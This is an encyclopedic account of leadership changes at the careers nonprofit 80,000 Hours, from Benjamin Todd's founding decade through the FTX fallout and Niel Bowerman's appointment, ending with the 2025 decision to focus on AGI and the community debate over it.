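# Leadership changes at 80,000 Hours, from Benjamin Todd to Niel Bowerman

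## Benjamin Todd's decade in charge and the 2022 handover to Howie Lempel

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit in London that gives people free advice on how to do good with their careers. It began among students at Oxford in 2011 and has since become one of the main routes into work on AI safety. Four people have led it. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder, ran it for about ten years and handed over to Howie Lempel in May 2022. Brenton Mayer became interim CEO late that year, and the organisation announced Niel Bowerman as its next CEO in January 2024. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

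Much of the organisation's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. They sort the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, factory farming or AI risk, and compare these before choosing where to work. Their ranking of AI risk depends partly on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or something similarly powerful will arrive. Earlier estimates strengthen the case for working on AI now. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, but under Todd it also advised on many others.

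### From a student talk to a staff of five

In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, a few weeks after he stepped down, Todd traced the organisation to a talk he gave in February 2011 with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher. Both were active in Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its founder, Toby Ord, argued that the best charities could do perhaps a thousand times as much good per pound as others. Todd and MacAskill reasoned that, if so, careers must also differ widely in how much good they do. In the talk, MacAskill argued for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Todd discussed research, government and advocacy, any of which might do even more good, but he recalled that nobody remembered his half. Some 20 to 25 people came, and perhaps six changed careers.

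Contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, credit Todd and MacAskill with founding the organisation in July 2011. However, Todd recalls that a listener named Richard Batty told MacAskill he should start an organisation, and that Batty and MacAskill set up "High Impact Careers" over the summer with Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade. Todd says he had drifted away for a few months but came back around August or September, took responsibility for the project and organised a vote on a new name because he hated the existing one.

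That November the group went to the press with the claim that a banker who donates can do more good than a doctor or charity worker. MacAskill got onto BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme at such short notice that the team wrote most of the website in one night. The publicity worked, but it led people to see 80,000 Hours as an organisation about earning to give. Todd said this reputation lasted until around 2015 or 2016 and was a big drawback. He thought university talks could have brought in the same serious recruits without the media coverage.

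Todd went full-time in July 2012, on about £15,000 a year. Over the next few years, he and a handful of colleagues tried many things and dropped many of them, including a careers pledge with its own small social network and a summer of interns who each wanted a separate project. In 2015, 80,000 Hours got into the Silicon Valley startup accelerator Y Combinator on its second attempt. The partners there urged startups to do one thing and hire almost nobody until it worked. Following this advice, Todd suspended one-on-one advising and had a team of about five work on online articles, chiefly a career guide written to rank well in search engines. By his figures, yearly web traffic rose from about 100,000 in 2014 to roughly 1.5 million in 2017, with about 150,000 newsletter subscribers. A 2020 post by 80,000 Hours cited survey results in which the organisation had become the biggest way people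 found out about effective altruism and got involved.

### Four programmes inside another charity

From 2017 the organisation broadened its work again, and by 2022 it had four programmes. The website published career advice, profiles of pressing problems and career reviews. The podcast consisted mostly of long interviews by Rob Wiblin, who had worked with Todd since 2012 and also conducted the June 2022 interview. The job board listed vacancies that staff thought unusually valuable, many outside effective altruist organisations. The advising programme offered one-on-one calls to people who applied through the website.

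Todd came to regard the way he had added these as a mistake, though he did not regret every addition. He thought the podcast was clearly worth starting, and was unsure whether turning down a colleague's offer to start one around 2013 had been an error. He faulted the reasoning behind the additions, because each new programme looked good at the margin while the loss of focus was hard to quantify. Headhunting, which means giving employers lists of promising candidates, split off from advising because Todd and a colleague guessed that it might be twice as effective. He told Wiblin that such rough estimates usually shrink once the work begins, and that he would now want a new programme to look about three times as good before starting it. He also thought the organisation was running two different kinds of business. An article or podcast episode can reach many more people at almost no extra cost,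 whereas doubling the number of advising calls takes about twice as many advisers.

At this time 80,000 Hours was legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several effective altruist projects and gave them shared operations support. (In May 2022 the pair was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism.) The public thought of the projects as separate nonprofits, and their leaders had considerable freedom in running them, but each leader reported directly to the charities' boards, so a board responsible for many projects had the final say over who ran 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2022, MacAskill was one of the British charity's five trustees. The arrangement lasted until 2025, when 80,000 Hours finished moving into two legal entities of its own, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025).

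### The growth of 2020 to 2022

Todd's last big plan was to grow the organisation. In his *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021), written for donors in November 2020 and published the following May, Todd argued that each programme now worked on its own terms and that the priority should shift from improving the programmes to enlarging them. He proposed adding 4.5 full-time equivalents in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022, which was ambitious for an organisation that had just aimed to add 2.5 in a year and added about one.

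Todd reorganised the management to make room for the growth. Arden Koehler ran the website, Bowerman the one-on-one team and Mayer internal systems, while Lempel, as chief of staff, managed Wiblin on the podcast. All four reported to Todd, and they included all three people who would lead the organisation after he left eighteen months later.

In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that its core team grew from 14 full-time equivalents in December 2020 to 25 in December 2022, one short of Todd's target. Over the same two years, podcast listening time doubled, and job board clicks and advising calls tripled. Time spent on the website grew by only about 10%, falling by 20% in 2021 and then rising by 38% in 2022 after a large increase in marketing. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing* records a $3 million grant for marketing in June 2022, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a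 large funder of effective altruist work that has since become Coefficient Giving.

Todd may not deserve all the credit for this, since the last seven months of the period came after he had left the post. The figures also measure use, whereas 80,000 Hours aimed to produce "plan changes", cases in which someone took a better career path because of its help. These had not always kept pace with the organisation's size. In his 2020 review, Todd found fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget, and called this disappointing.

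Earlier counts had also been too generous. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of errors, describes how Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the most impressive plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it a significantly smaller role than the review had, and Cotra estimated that the review overstated the organisation's effect on the cases it tracked by a factor of two. Staff tightened the standard and named this the most important mistake they had found in 2019. In June 2022 Todd hoped that year would finally beat 2017 for plan changes, but said nobody would know for a few years.

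### Why Todd left

In the notice that 80,000 Hours sent to its readers in May 2022, Todd wrote that he was stepping down because, after ten years as CEO, he had become "less excited about overseeing several aspects of the organisation's on-going operation".

Todd told Wiblin a few weeks later that his motivation had been slipping since around 2017. He liked writing and spreading ideas, and for most of the organisation's history he had done two jobs, as CEO and as head of product and author of much of its central content. With almost 30 staff and more arriving, management left him less and less time for writing. The organisation also had four programmes, each under what he called a "mini CEO", which were harder to run than one programme of the same total size, and most of them did not produce the kind of content he cared about. He said the organisation now needed someone who wanted management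 to be their main focus.

Other causes were more personal. In 2016 the team had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, expecting to hire better there and to be nearer the centre of both effective altruism and the technology industry. Todd lost his circle of friends outside the movement, and the move helped end a relationship of almost five years. The expected benefits mostly did not materialise. In two years the organisation hired one American, Lempel, who asked over dinner in Berkeley whether they should consider going back. The team returned to London in 2019. Todd thought the episode had left him less willing to make sacrifices for the job. The flat web traffic after 2017 also wore on him, as did the repetition, since he was on about his tenth annual review.

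As a departing chief executive talking to an old colleague on the organisation's own podcast, Todd was unlikely to face hard questions. But evidence from well before he resigned supports the central part of his account, that he had too little time to write. In the 2018 entries on the mistakes list, staff explained that two major articles on "career capital" (the skills, connections and credentials that help a person to have an impact later) had gone unpublished because Todd was short of time to write, so an old article continued to misrepresent the organisation's views. The 2019 entries estimated that running the London office search and fit-out took him perhaps 200 hours, and described the work as distracting and somewhat demotivating for him, for the same reason. These sources show little sign of a quarrel over strategy and no sign of a dispute about AI.

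### Lempel's appointment

Todd wrote in the notice that "we asked the board to investigate" the choice of successor, and that the board recommended Lempel as the best person to take the organisation to its next level of scale. He did not describe the investigation further or mention any other candidates, so it is hard to judge how open the selection was. That criterion fits the growth plan and Todd's view of what the job had become.

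Lempel was also the easy practical choice, because as chief of staff he was already doing several parts of the CEO's work. He had left Yale Law School after two years to become Open Philanthropy's first programme officer for global catastrophic risks, and had earlier worked at the Brookings Institution and the Manhattan district attorney's office. 80,000 Hours had close ties to Open Philanthropy, from which it had received over $9.8 million by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry.

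Lempel was to take the title that same week and complete the transfer in about a month. Todd became president, a post with no set responsibilities, in which he hoped to write, help with outreach and advise on strategy and the website. He also had a list of other effective altruist projects to explore. He is still president, and on his website he says he writes about AI in that role and advises projects that aim to reduce its risks. He also describes a book on careers, published in May 2026.

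Lempel's appointment as CEO was permanent. Neither he nor Todd called it interim, and 80,000 Hours (2024) later listed both men as former CEOs. In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Lempel went on leave from 80,000 Hours to become interim CEO of the British Effective Ventures charity. He later returned to work at Open Philanthropy, whose biography of him describes only the Effective Ventures job as interim.

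Lempel did not announce a turn to AI when he took over, either. In his note to readers he promised an update on plans after the second quarter and said that he did not currently expect it to contain "any major changes to our strategic direction". He was looking forward to scaling up the four existing programmes. The output of those weeks was correspondingly mixed. The June round-up *EA Organization Updates* (Lizka, 2022) lists a new profile of climate change, a post by Todd on preventing pandemics and a career review about collecting data for AI alignment, with podcast episodes on malaria, nuclear weapons and deworming. Most of this work must have been under way before Lempel took over, so it reflects the organisation he inherited more than his own preferences.

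Staff nonetheless gave AI a higher priority than this range of topics suggested. Between about 2017 and 2019, by its own account, 80,000 Hours had made AI seem a higher priority than it was. When Mayer informally polled some highly engaged members of the movement in early 2020, they thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. Staff responded by giving other problems more prominence. They decided against a blunt post telling most effective altruists to work on something else, because readers had taken a similar correction about earning to give much further than staff intended. By July 2022, two months into Lempel's tenure, staff had written in the organisation's list of mistakes that recent content had probably underemphasised how high a priority AI was for them, and that AI safety was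 "probably the most pressing problem of our time".

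## Interim leadership after the FTX collapse and the choice of Niel Bowerman

Lempel had been CEO for about six months when FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the main donors to effective altruist work and was later convicted of fraud. 80,000 Hours lost Lempel as CEO within days because it was legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), and it had no permanent CEO until January 2024.

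### How the collapse reached 80,000 Hours

EV's projects were not separate legal entities, so a claim against either of its two charities was a problem for all the projects. The British charity, EV UK, held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Two of EV UK's five trustees had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which the foundation had created. The other trustees excluded both men from decisions about FTX. EV UK reported the matter to the Commission on 19 November, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later.

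EV was badly equipped for this. It had grown to around a dozen projects, and neither charity had a CEO. Zach Robinson (2024) recalled in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that in mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had only just started. Writing for the boards in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rebecca Kagan (2023) explained that after the collapse the trustees were doing executives' work. The British board therefore made Lempel its interim CEO in mid-November, and he took leave from 80,000 Hours. In December Brenton Mayer, the director of internal systems, became interim CEO of 80,000 Hours. He was a former doctor who had joined in 2017. Robinson became interim CEO of the American charity in January 2023.

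The boards announced Lempel's new role on 30 January 2023, about eleven weeks after he started, and admitted that the delay was a mistake. Readers were unsure who now reported to whom. Kagan replied that the project leads still ran their own projects and reported to the boards on most matters, while the interim CEOs dealt with problems that affected a whole charity. Lempel could set policies that Mayer had to follow, but he was not Mayer's manager.

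When the inquiry ended in May 2024, the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly after the collapse, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money. It was more critical of EV UK's earlier practices. The charity had begun requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts only in October 2022, and it had not followed its own financial policies as its income grew. Before the inquiry ended, the two charities had also settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. They paid it $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, as Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV*. He added that an outside law firm, Mintz, had found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud.

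Apart from the loss of Lempel, the most immediate effect on 80,000 Hours was on staff time. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours described the disruption as significant and said its staff were spending substantially more time dealing with management across the EV group.

### Bankman-Fried and the advice on earning to give

In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), 80,000 Hours staff acknowledged that they had celebrated Bankman-Fried as a model of a high-impact career and had written about encouraging him to earn to give. They began removing favourable mentions of him but kept some that seemed important for transparency. At the end of November, they removed links to the Future Fund, which they had recommended as a place to work or apply for funding.

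Todd, Koehler and Cody Fenwick made a fuller revision in May 2023, with some input from other staff. According to 80,000 Hours (2023), they changed the article on earning to give to use Bankman-Fried as a negative example and to express more scepticism about very ambitious versions of the path, without ruling them out. Other articles gained warnings about ambition and the responsibilities of people with a lot of influence. The revised advice was to limit possible harm before pursuing possible gains, and to avoid things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards even when they appear to serve a greater good.

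The three also toned down the site's language about maximising, changing references to doing the most good to doing "more good". Staff disagreed on the details, but they generally thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise naively had contributed to the collapse. They put slightly less emphasis on joining the effective altruism community, whose record now looked murkier to them. They began to vet the people they featured as case studies more carefully, and removed founding a new project from the list of priority paths, partly because there was now less money for such projects.

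These were mostly changes of emphasis. 80,000 Hours said it stood by the vast majority of its advice, and none of the changes it listed altered AI's place among its recommended problems. Its later decision to focus on AGI does not appear to have come from this review.

### Mayer's year in charge

When Mayer took over, 80,000 Hours still planned to grow fast. It aimed to add 12 people in 2023, an increase of roughly 50%, and set a baseline budget, before marketing, of $8.8 million for that year and $13.7 million for 2024. Much of the hiring went ahead, and according to the 80,000 Hours review of 2023 to mid-2025, staff and contractors rose 41%, from about 24 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 34 in 2023. This count includes the organisation's share of EV's operations staff, so it is not exactly comparable with the plan. In 2023 the team also restarted headhunting, which it had paused in January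 2021, and published a second edition of the career guide, which used Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

Some EA Forum users questioned whether the extra staff were achieving much. Commenting on a fundraising post that December, GMcGowan pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% in the year while only one key measure, clicks on job vacancies, had moved significantly. Bowerman replied for the organisation in 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2023), *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, that time spent on the website mostly followed marketing spending, which had not grown dramatically that year. He also said that the advising team had lost a manager and put more of its effort into headhunting and the quality of calls. Some of the new staff worked on internal systems, so they would not raise these measures directly. Bowerman expected some diminishing returns from further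 hiring but argued that growth was still well worth its cost. John Salter complained that he had given little evidence for this.

The full-year figures were better than the ones GMcGowan had seen. According to the later 80,000 Hours review, vacancy clicks rose by 81% in 2023, time on the website by 28% and podcast listening by 11%. Advising calls rose by only 6%, so his criticism applies best to advising, the service that depends most on staff time.

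The interim period disrupted planning more than daily work. In the December post, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman asked for money to cover only the nine months to mid-2024, a "shorter-term maintenance approach" that would let the next CEO shape the longer-term plans. The post also mentions underspending and "reduced expansion" in 2023. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, well below the $13.7 million once planned for that year even without marketing, though the loss of FTX money from the wider movement may explain some of the gap.

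80,000 Hours reached a similar verdict in the review, calling the long run of CEO changes and interim arrangements challenging because it "made it harder to make ambitious, long-term plans" and created uncertainty. Staff wrote this under Bowerman and contrasted that period with the stability since his appointment, so they had some reason to emphasise the contrast. But the short budget of December 2023, which dates from before anyone knew who would get the job, supports their account.

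### The search for a permanent CEO

Lempel was formally on leave for most of 2023, and in October he decided not to come back. He announced this in a post about his successor at EV UK, *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* (Lempel, 2023), writing that he was taking a new role at Open Philanthropy and that Mayer would carry on "for the time being". He gave no reason for preferring the new job. By then he had spent nearly a year on EV's crisis, compared with six months running 80,000 Hours.

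The vacancy notice appeared on 29 November, with a deadline of 10 December for expressions of interest. The new CEO would set the organisation's strategy, including its target audiences and measures of impact, hire and fire senior staff, and manage relations with major donors. 80,000 Hours said it was "more likely than not" that the job would go to someone already on staff. It therefore also invited interest in posts that a promotion might leave empty, such as the directors of internal systems, the website and special projects, the last of which was Bowerman's job.

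A committee of five ran the selection, and at least four of them had ties to 80,000 Hours or its main funder:

- Rob Wiblin, the podcast host, was on the staff and so was helping to choose the head of his own organisation.
- Will MacAskill had cofounded it, and had been an EV UK trustee when FTX collapsed.
- Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, had joined its governing board in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, which also lists her as an outside adviser.
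- Max Daniel had worked since November 2022 at Open Philanthropy, as Open Philanthropy's page on him records, on a team that builds up the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. Before that he was MacAskill's chief of staff, as Daniel mentions in his EA Forum profile.
- Simran Dhaliwal was the fifth member.

Open Philanthropy, Daniel's employer, had already promised 80% of the general budget for the nine months from October 2023, so it had a large stake in the result. These people knew the organisation well, which is useful in judging who could run it, but they were less well placed to ask whether it needed someone from outside its own circle.

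The committee considered three internal candidates, dozens of people others had suggested and dozens more who applied. 80,000 Hours did not name the other candidates. The committee scored the leading candidates on eight qualities: good judgement, the ability to inspire, social skills, making good use of other people, drive, adaptability and resilience, commitment to the mission, and a deep understanding of the organisation. An internal candidate would have had an obvious advantage in understanding the organisation and probably in commitment to the mission.

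The committee used staff surveys, take-home work tests, and each candidate's own assessment of their biggest successes and mistakes. The directors of 80,000 Hours described the organisation's general situation. The committee also asked for the views of Todd, Lempel and Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the one-on-one programme. The boards of both EV charities then approved the committee's choice, and in January 2024 Wiblin announced that Niel Bowerman would be CEO.

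The public learned far more about this process than about Lempel's selection in 2022, but it did not learn the scores, the staff's survey answers, or how close the decision was. Wiblin wrote that the committee agreed on Bowerman "by the end of its deliberations", so its members may have disagreed earlier.

### Why the committee chose Bowerman

Bowerman began as a climate scientist. He earned a doctorate in climate physics at Oxford, was a member of Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team, and advised the office of the president of the Maldives on climate science. He had planned to advise governments or NGOs. According to 80,000 Hours' profile *Niel Bowerman*, a Giving What We Can event in Oxford immediately persuaded him to rethink this. He considered earning to give in finance, but after several months decided to work at effective altruist organisations instead, and helped set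 up 80,000 Hours.

He was also at the Centre for Effective Altruism from the start. 80,000 Hours now calls him a cofounder, as it does MacAskill, though its older profile credited him with cofounding the centre's outreach group. He then became assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity, including from AI. There he worked on operations, fundraising and media, and helped raise an extra £3 million while the institute roughly doubled in size.

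Bowerman joined 80,000 Hours in 2017. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours credited him with helping the one-on-one team nearly double its yearly calls, leading the review of 2021 and 2022, and helping to oversee the growth of the job board, which by then listed about 400 jobs a month and had helped fill at least 200 roles. The committee liked his habit of starting projects and handing them to other people, and was impressed by his frankness about his weaknesses. One commenter recalled that in the movement's early days he got dinner for more than 20 people by walking back and forth between two neighbouring restaurants until each had undercut the other, then passing them the phone to settle it themselves.

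Of the committee's reasons for choosing Bowerman to lead 80,000 Hours, the most important for what came later was its belief that his drive would help him to "shift its strategy to keep up with events in the world". It also praised his use of evidence in hard strategic decisions. Wiblin did not say which events he meant or how the strategy should change. He most likely had AI in mind, since a month earlier 80,000 Hours and Bowerman had written that AI-related catastrophe was the most pressing problem many of their users could work on, and Wiblin singled out Bowerman's 2019 article on AI policy careers as ahead of its time. The committee wanted a CEO who would change the strategy, but nothing it published shows that it had already settled on the AGI focus announced a year later. Bowerman's own message in the announcement of his appointment spoke only of "the world's most pressing problems".

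Mayer welcomed the choice and expected to stay as chief operations officer under Bowerman. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed Mayer as director of special projects, the post Bowerman held before his promotion.

### Independence from Effective Ventures

During the search, 80,000 Hours decided to leave EV. Its staff had considered leaving at various points since about 2020 and examined the idea seriously in May 2023, well before EV decided to close down. In December 2023, after the FTX settlement, Robinson announced that all of EV's projects would become independent over the next one to two years, because the crisis had made the downsides of centralisation much clearer. 80,000 Hours published its own decision on 18 December.

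80,000 Hours gave three reasons for becoming independent in *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*. It wanted a governing structure that suited its purpose and operations systems designed for its own staff. It also wanted to depend less on other entities, because that dependence exposed it to financial, legal and reputational risks. It had faced such risks the previous year, when donations to Effective Ventures drew its projects into FTX's bankruptcy and an inquiry.

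The spin-out from EV took more than 15 months. 80,000 Hours had to take over work that EV had done for it, including finance, human resources and governance. Its operations team added seven people and split into three teams. 80,000 Hours completed the spin-out on 1 April 2025 as two British entities. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company, houses the programmes and the operations staff. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

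As 80,000 Hours listed them in May 2025, the company's five directors were:

| Director | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Deputy director of talent and operations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models |
| Alex Lawsen | Senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, and formerly advising manager at 80,000 Hours |
| Anna Weldon | Chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, previously on an EV board |
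| Joshua Rosenberg | Head of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Previously chief executive of METR, which measures what AI systems can do |

Weldon was also one of the foundation's three trustees. The others were Susan Shi, EV's general counsel, and Katie Hearsum, chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy, who chairs the board. 80,000 Hours lists Hearsum on its website among the people who it says changed their careers because of its help.

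The main change for Bowerman was who supervised him. EV's trustees had worked more hours than most charity trustees do, but Robinson thought they still had too little time for each project to provide the best oversight. The directors of 80,000 Hours Limited oversee only one organisation and do not have to deal with crises at other projects. They had existing ties to it, however. Lawsen had worked there and was employed by its main funder, and Weldon had helped oversee it for EV.

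80,000 Hours expected the move to give it more control over matters such as its systems and staff benefits, but not to change its programmes. In November 2026, it still listed Bowerman as CEO and the same five directors on its board. By then, Weldon had become chief of staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Lawsen was working on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

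## Why 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025, and the objections

On 20 March 2025, fourteen months after Bowerman became CEO, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI. It published a version of the announcement on its own website in April. AI was already its top-ranked problem, so the change was mainly in how staff would spend their time. Some programmes already worked mostly on AI, and the others would now do the same.

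### The emphasis on AI before 2025

In the forum announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) acknowledged that its investment in AI had varied over the years and between programmes. Advising and headhunting leaned towards AI. For several years, the advisers had accepted applicants based on their interest in the organisation's top problems, especially AI, and the headhunters had focused on AI because they lacked the capacity to cover more.

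Expectations about AI also influenced the decision to restart headhunting in 2023, when Mayer was interim CEO and Bowerman had not yet taken over. Staff had paused the programme partly because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising. 80,000 Hours explained in its later review that by 2023 it knew more candidates and there were more suitable jobs, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. Staff also thought it more likely than before that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a vast scale, would arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive.

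The podcast and website remained much broader. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, counted only about 12 episodes focused on AI among the 38 on the main feed in 2024. On the website, *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (October 2024) ranked problems by their scale, how much others neglected them and how easy it was to make progress. It moved factory farming into the top group, roughly level with nuclear weapons but still below AI, and estimated spending on the problem at only about $410 million a year. It moved climate change down to the level of global health, mainly because climate change already attracted more than a trillion dollars a year.

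The same update introduced a category of "emerging challenges" for problems, such as the moral status of digital minds, that might be extremely pressing but have hardly any established field. Staff were also writing or considering new articles on global health, wild animal suffering and invertebrate welfare.

Five months later 80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. This overturned the editorial plan that accompanied the October ranking, though not the ranking itself, which already placed AI above factory farming. At least one critic of the new strategy found the sequence confusing. 80,000 Hours revised the ranking again in June. The main additions, described in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), were problems that AGI might cause or worsen, with AI-enabled power grabs near the top.

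### The argument for narrowing

80,000 Hours narrowed its focus partly because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Bowerman said in a comment that the organization mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind internally, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

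The forum post offered only brief support for the date. 80,000 Hours staff cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website; an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit AI's growth; the views of people inside the leading companies; and a discussion of short timelines by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join the staff. They left the full defence to other publications. The website version omits this list and refers readers to Todd's article on the case for AGI by 2030.

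80,000 Hours has since softened this premise. After January 2026, it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It explained in a note that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period more than an even chance.

80,000 Hours also claimed in its announcement that AGI carries significant risks, that few people work on reducing them, and that there is limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms are set. It gave almost no argument there for these claims, which it had defended elsewhere for years. Staff reasoned that they could help more people to act in time, and that they lacked the capacity to cover AI well while also writing about everything else. Since the organisation was cause-impartial, meaning it chose problems by how much good it could do by working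 on them, they concluded that it should put its next efforts where they would do the most good.

These arguments, if correct, show only that AI deserved more of the organisation's effort. To justify narrowing its focus, 80,000 Hours also had to believe that it would do more good by specialising than as a general adviser that attracted a wide audience and told it that AI came first. Staff recognised that people might doubt this "irrespective of their views about AI", and much of the debate that followed was about it. They called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

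80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles and podcast episodes available, though it might promote those on topics other than AGI less. The job board would still list other work but be more selective about it. The organisation would also go ahead with a commercial edition of its career guide, which covers many problems. Staff would judge new projects by how much they helped AI go better, so they could choose an article on biosecurity over one more directly about AI. They said that most of the very best career options now involved AGI, but that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on it. For other causes they recommended Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, two smaller career-advice organisations, and they invited people to start new ones for biosecurity or nuclear security.

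80,000 Hours also promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, but named none in the announcement. A commenter called untanglerfish asked the organization to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level.

### Whether a central organisation should back one cause

The two comments with the most votes were critical, but both commenters accepted part of the case. One of them, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time and agreed that it was probably the most important cause. He thought there was still too much uncertainty for a central effective altruism organisation to go "all-in" on it. He argued that prioritising existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, may depend on contested moral views. These include longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future, and what philosophers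 call fanaticism, which lets small chances of enormous outcomes outweigh nearly everything else. He added that shorter timelines did not clearly make AGI more dangerous, since there had been both progress and setbacks.

Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to put them first without fanaticism, though doing so might require caring somewhat about future generations. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, took a position closer to zdgroff's. He wrote that people can worry about extinction for ordinary reasons, but that ranking it above every other cause probably requires something like longtermism, because work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term. The two sides did not resolve their disagreement, which was more about how far an organisation should hedge when it might be wrong than about which cause ranks first.

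Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, objected that 80,000 Hours was moving away from treating effective altruism as a question. In a later exchange, Koehler rejected another critic's charge that staff now considered the analysis finished. She wrote that they had always needed a proxy for doing good, and had merely changed it from career changes in general to work on AGI. To show that they were still inquiring, she described Bowerman spending several weeks considering which AGI problems were most pressing, including coups, digital minds and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. Her examples show staff debating priorities within AGI, but not still comparing AGI with other causes, which was the part of the inquiry Plaut feared losing.

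### A separate brand for AI

Rockwell, whose comment drew the most votes, expected the new work to be valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under another name. The existing organisation had been refined over thirteen years, ranked well in search results and had the community's trust. Smaller projects could not replace it quickly. Rockwell also argued that a world close to AGI would still need specialists in nuclear risk and pandemics, including people who doubted the timelines.

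Fenwick replied that staff had considered a separate website and might still create one. In the meantime, they had to decide what to do with the existing one, which did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Koehler added that building a new organisation would take a lot of time. When Rebecca Herbst suggested spinning out the non-AI work instead, Fenwick said there was no distinct part of 80,000 Hours to detach, because the new strategy continued a direction it had followed for years.

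Jakob Lohmar argued that effective altruism needs a general career adviser and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate, so it should remain one. A commenter called Jason replied that, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours should focus on AI careers if the movement needs a strong adviser on them immediately and no other organisation is ready to provide one. The choice depends on which of the two roles someone else could fill more easily. Jason did not think career advice was a natural monopoly, and noted that two other organisations already offered it. Lohmar thought the brand made 80,000 Hours better suited to the general role. But the brand also let it reach people about AI faster than a new organisation could, so the brand's value does not by itself favour either role.

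The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the obvious candidate to fill the gap in general career advice. It was then led by Zachary Robinson, the former interim CEO of EV's American charity. Oscar Howie, his chief of staff, wrote that CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach and promote effective altruism as a way of thinking, without recommending a single cause. Howie respected 80,000 Hours' decision but was sad that such a strong team would no longer serve the wider movement as directly. When Ula Zarosa asked whether CEA could quickly set up a general job board and advisory service, Robinson said he wanted these to exist but that CEA was not the right place for them for now, because it lacked the staff and systems. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work.

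Other commenters welcomed the change. Agustín Covarrubias had worried that large organisations would respond too slowly to AI. Larks considered the change a good example of cause neutrality, since 80,000 Hours had never covered every cause and was following its own view of where people could do the most good. The commenter calebp expected 80,000 Hours to find it easier to hire people who knew and cared a lot about AI. He also preferred an open change of direction to senior staff leaving and a very different team taking over the old name.

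### Newcomers, university groups and tone

Håkon Harnes pointed out that many people discover effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and consider AI only later. Romain Barbe wrote that he would have skipped a website about AI careers when he was looking for ways to do good. Because he found a general one instead, he eventually came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI work.

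A fall in newcomers would matter because the organisation had become important to the movement's growth. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other answer. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours would lower the 59% figure to about 53%. The survey also predates the announcement, so it gives an idea of how much the movement could lose but doesn't predict the actual loss.

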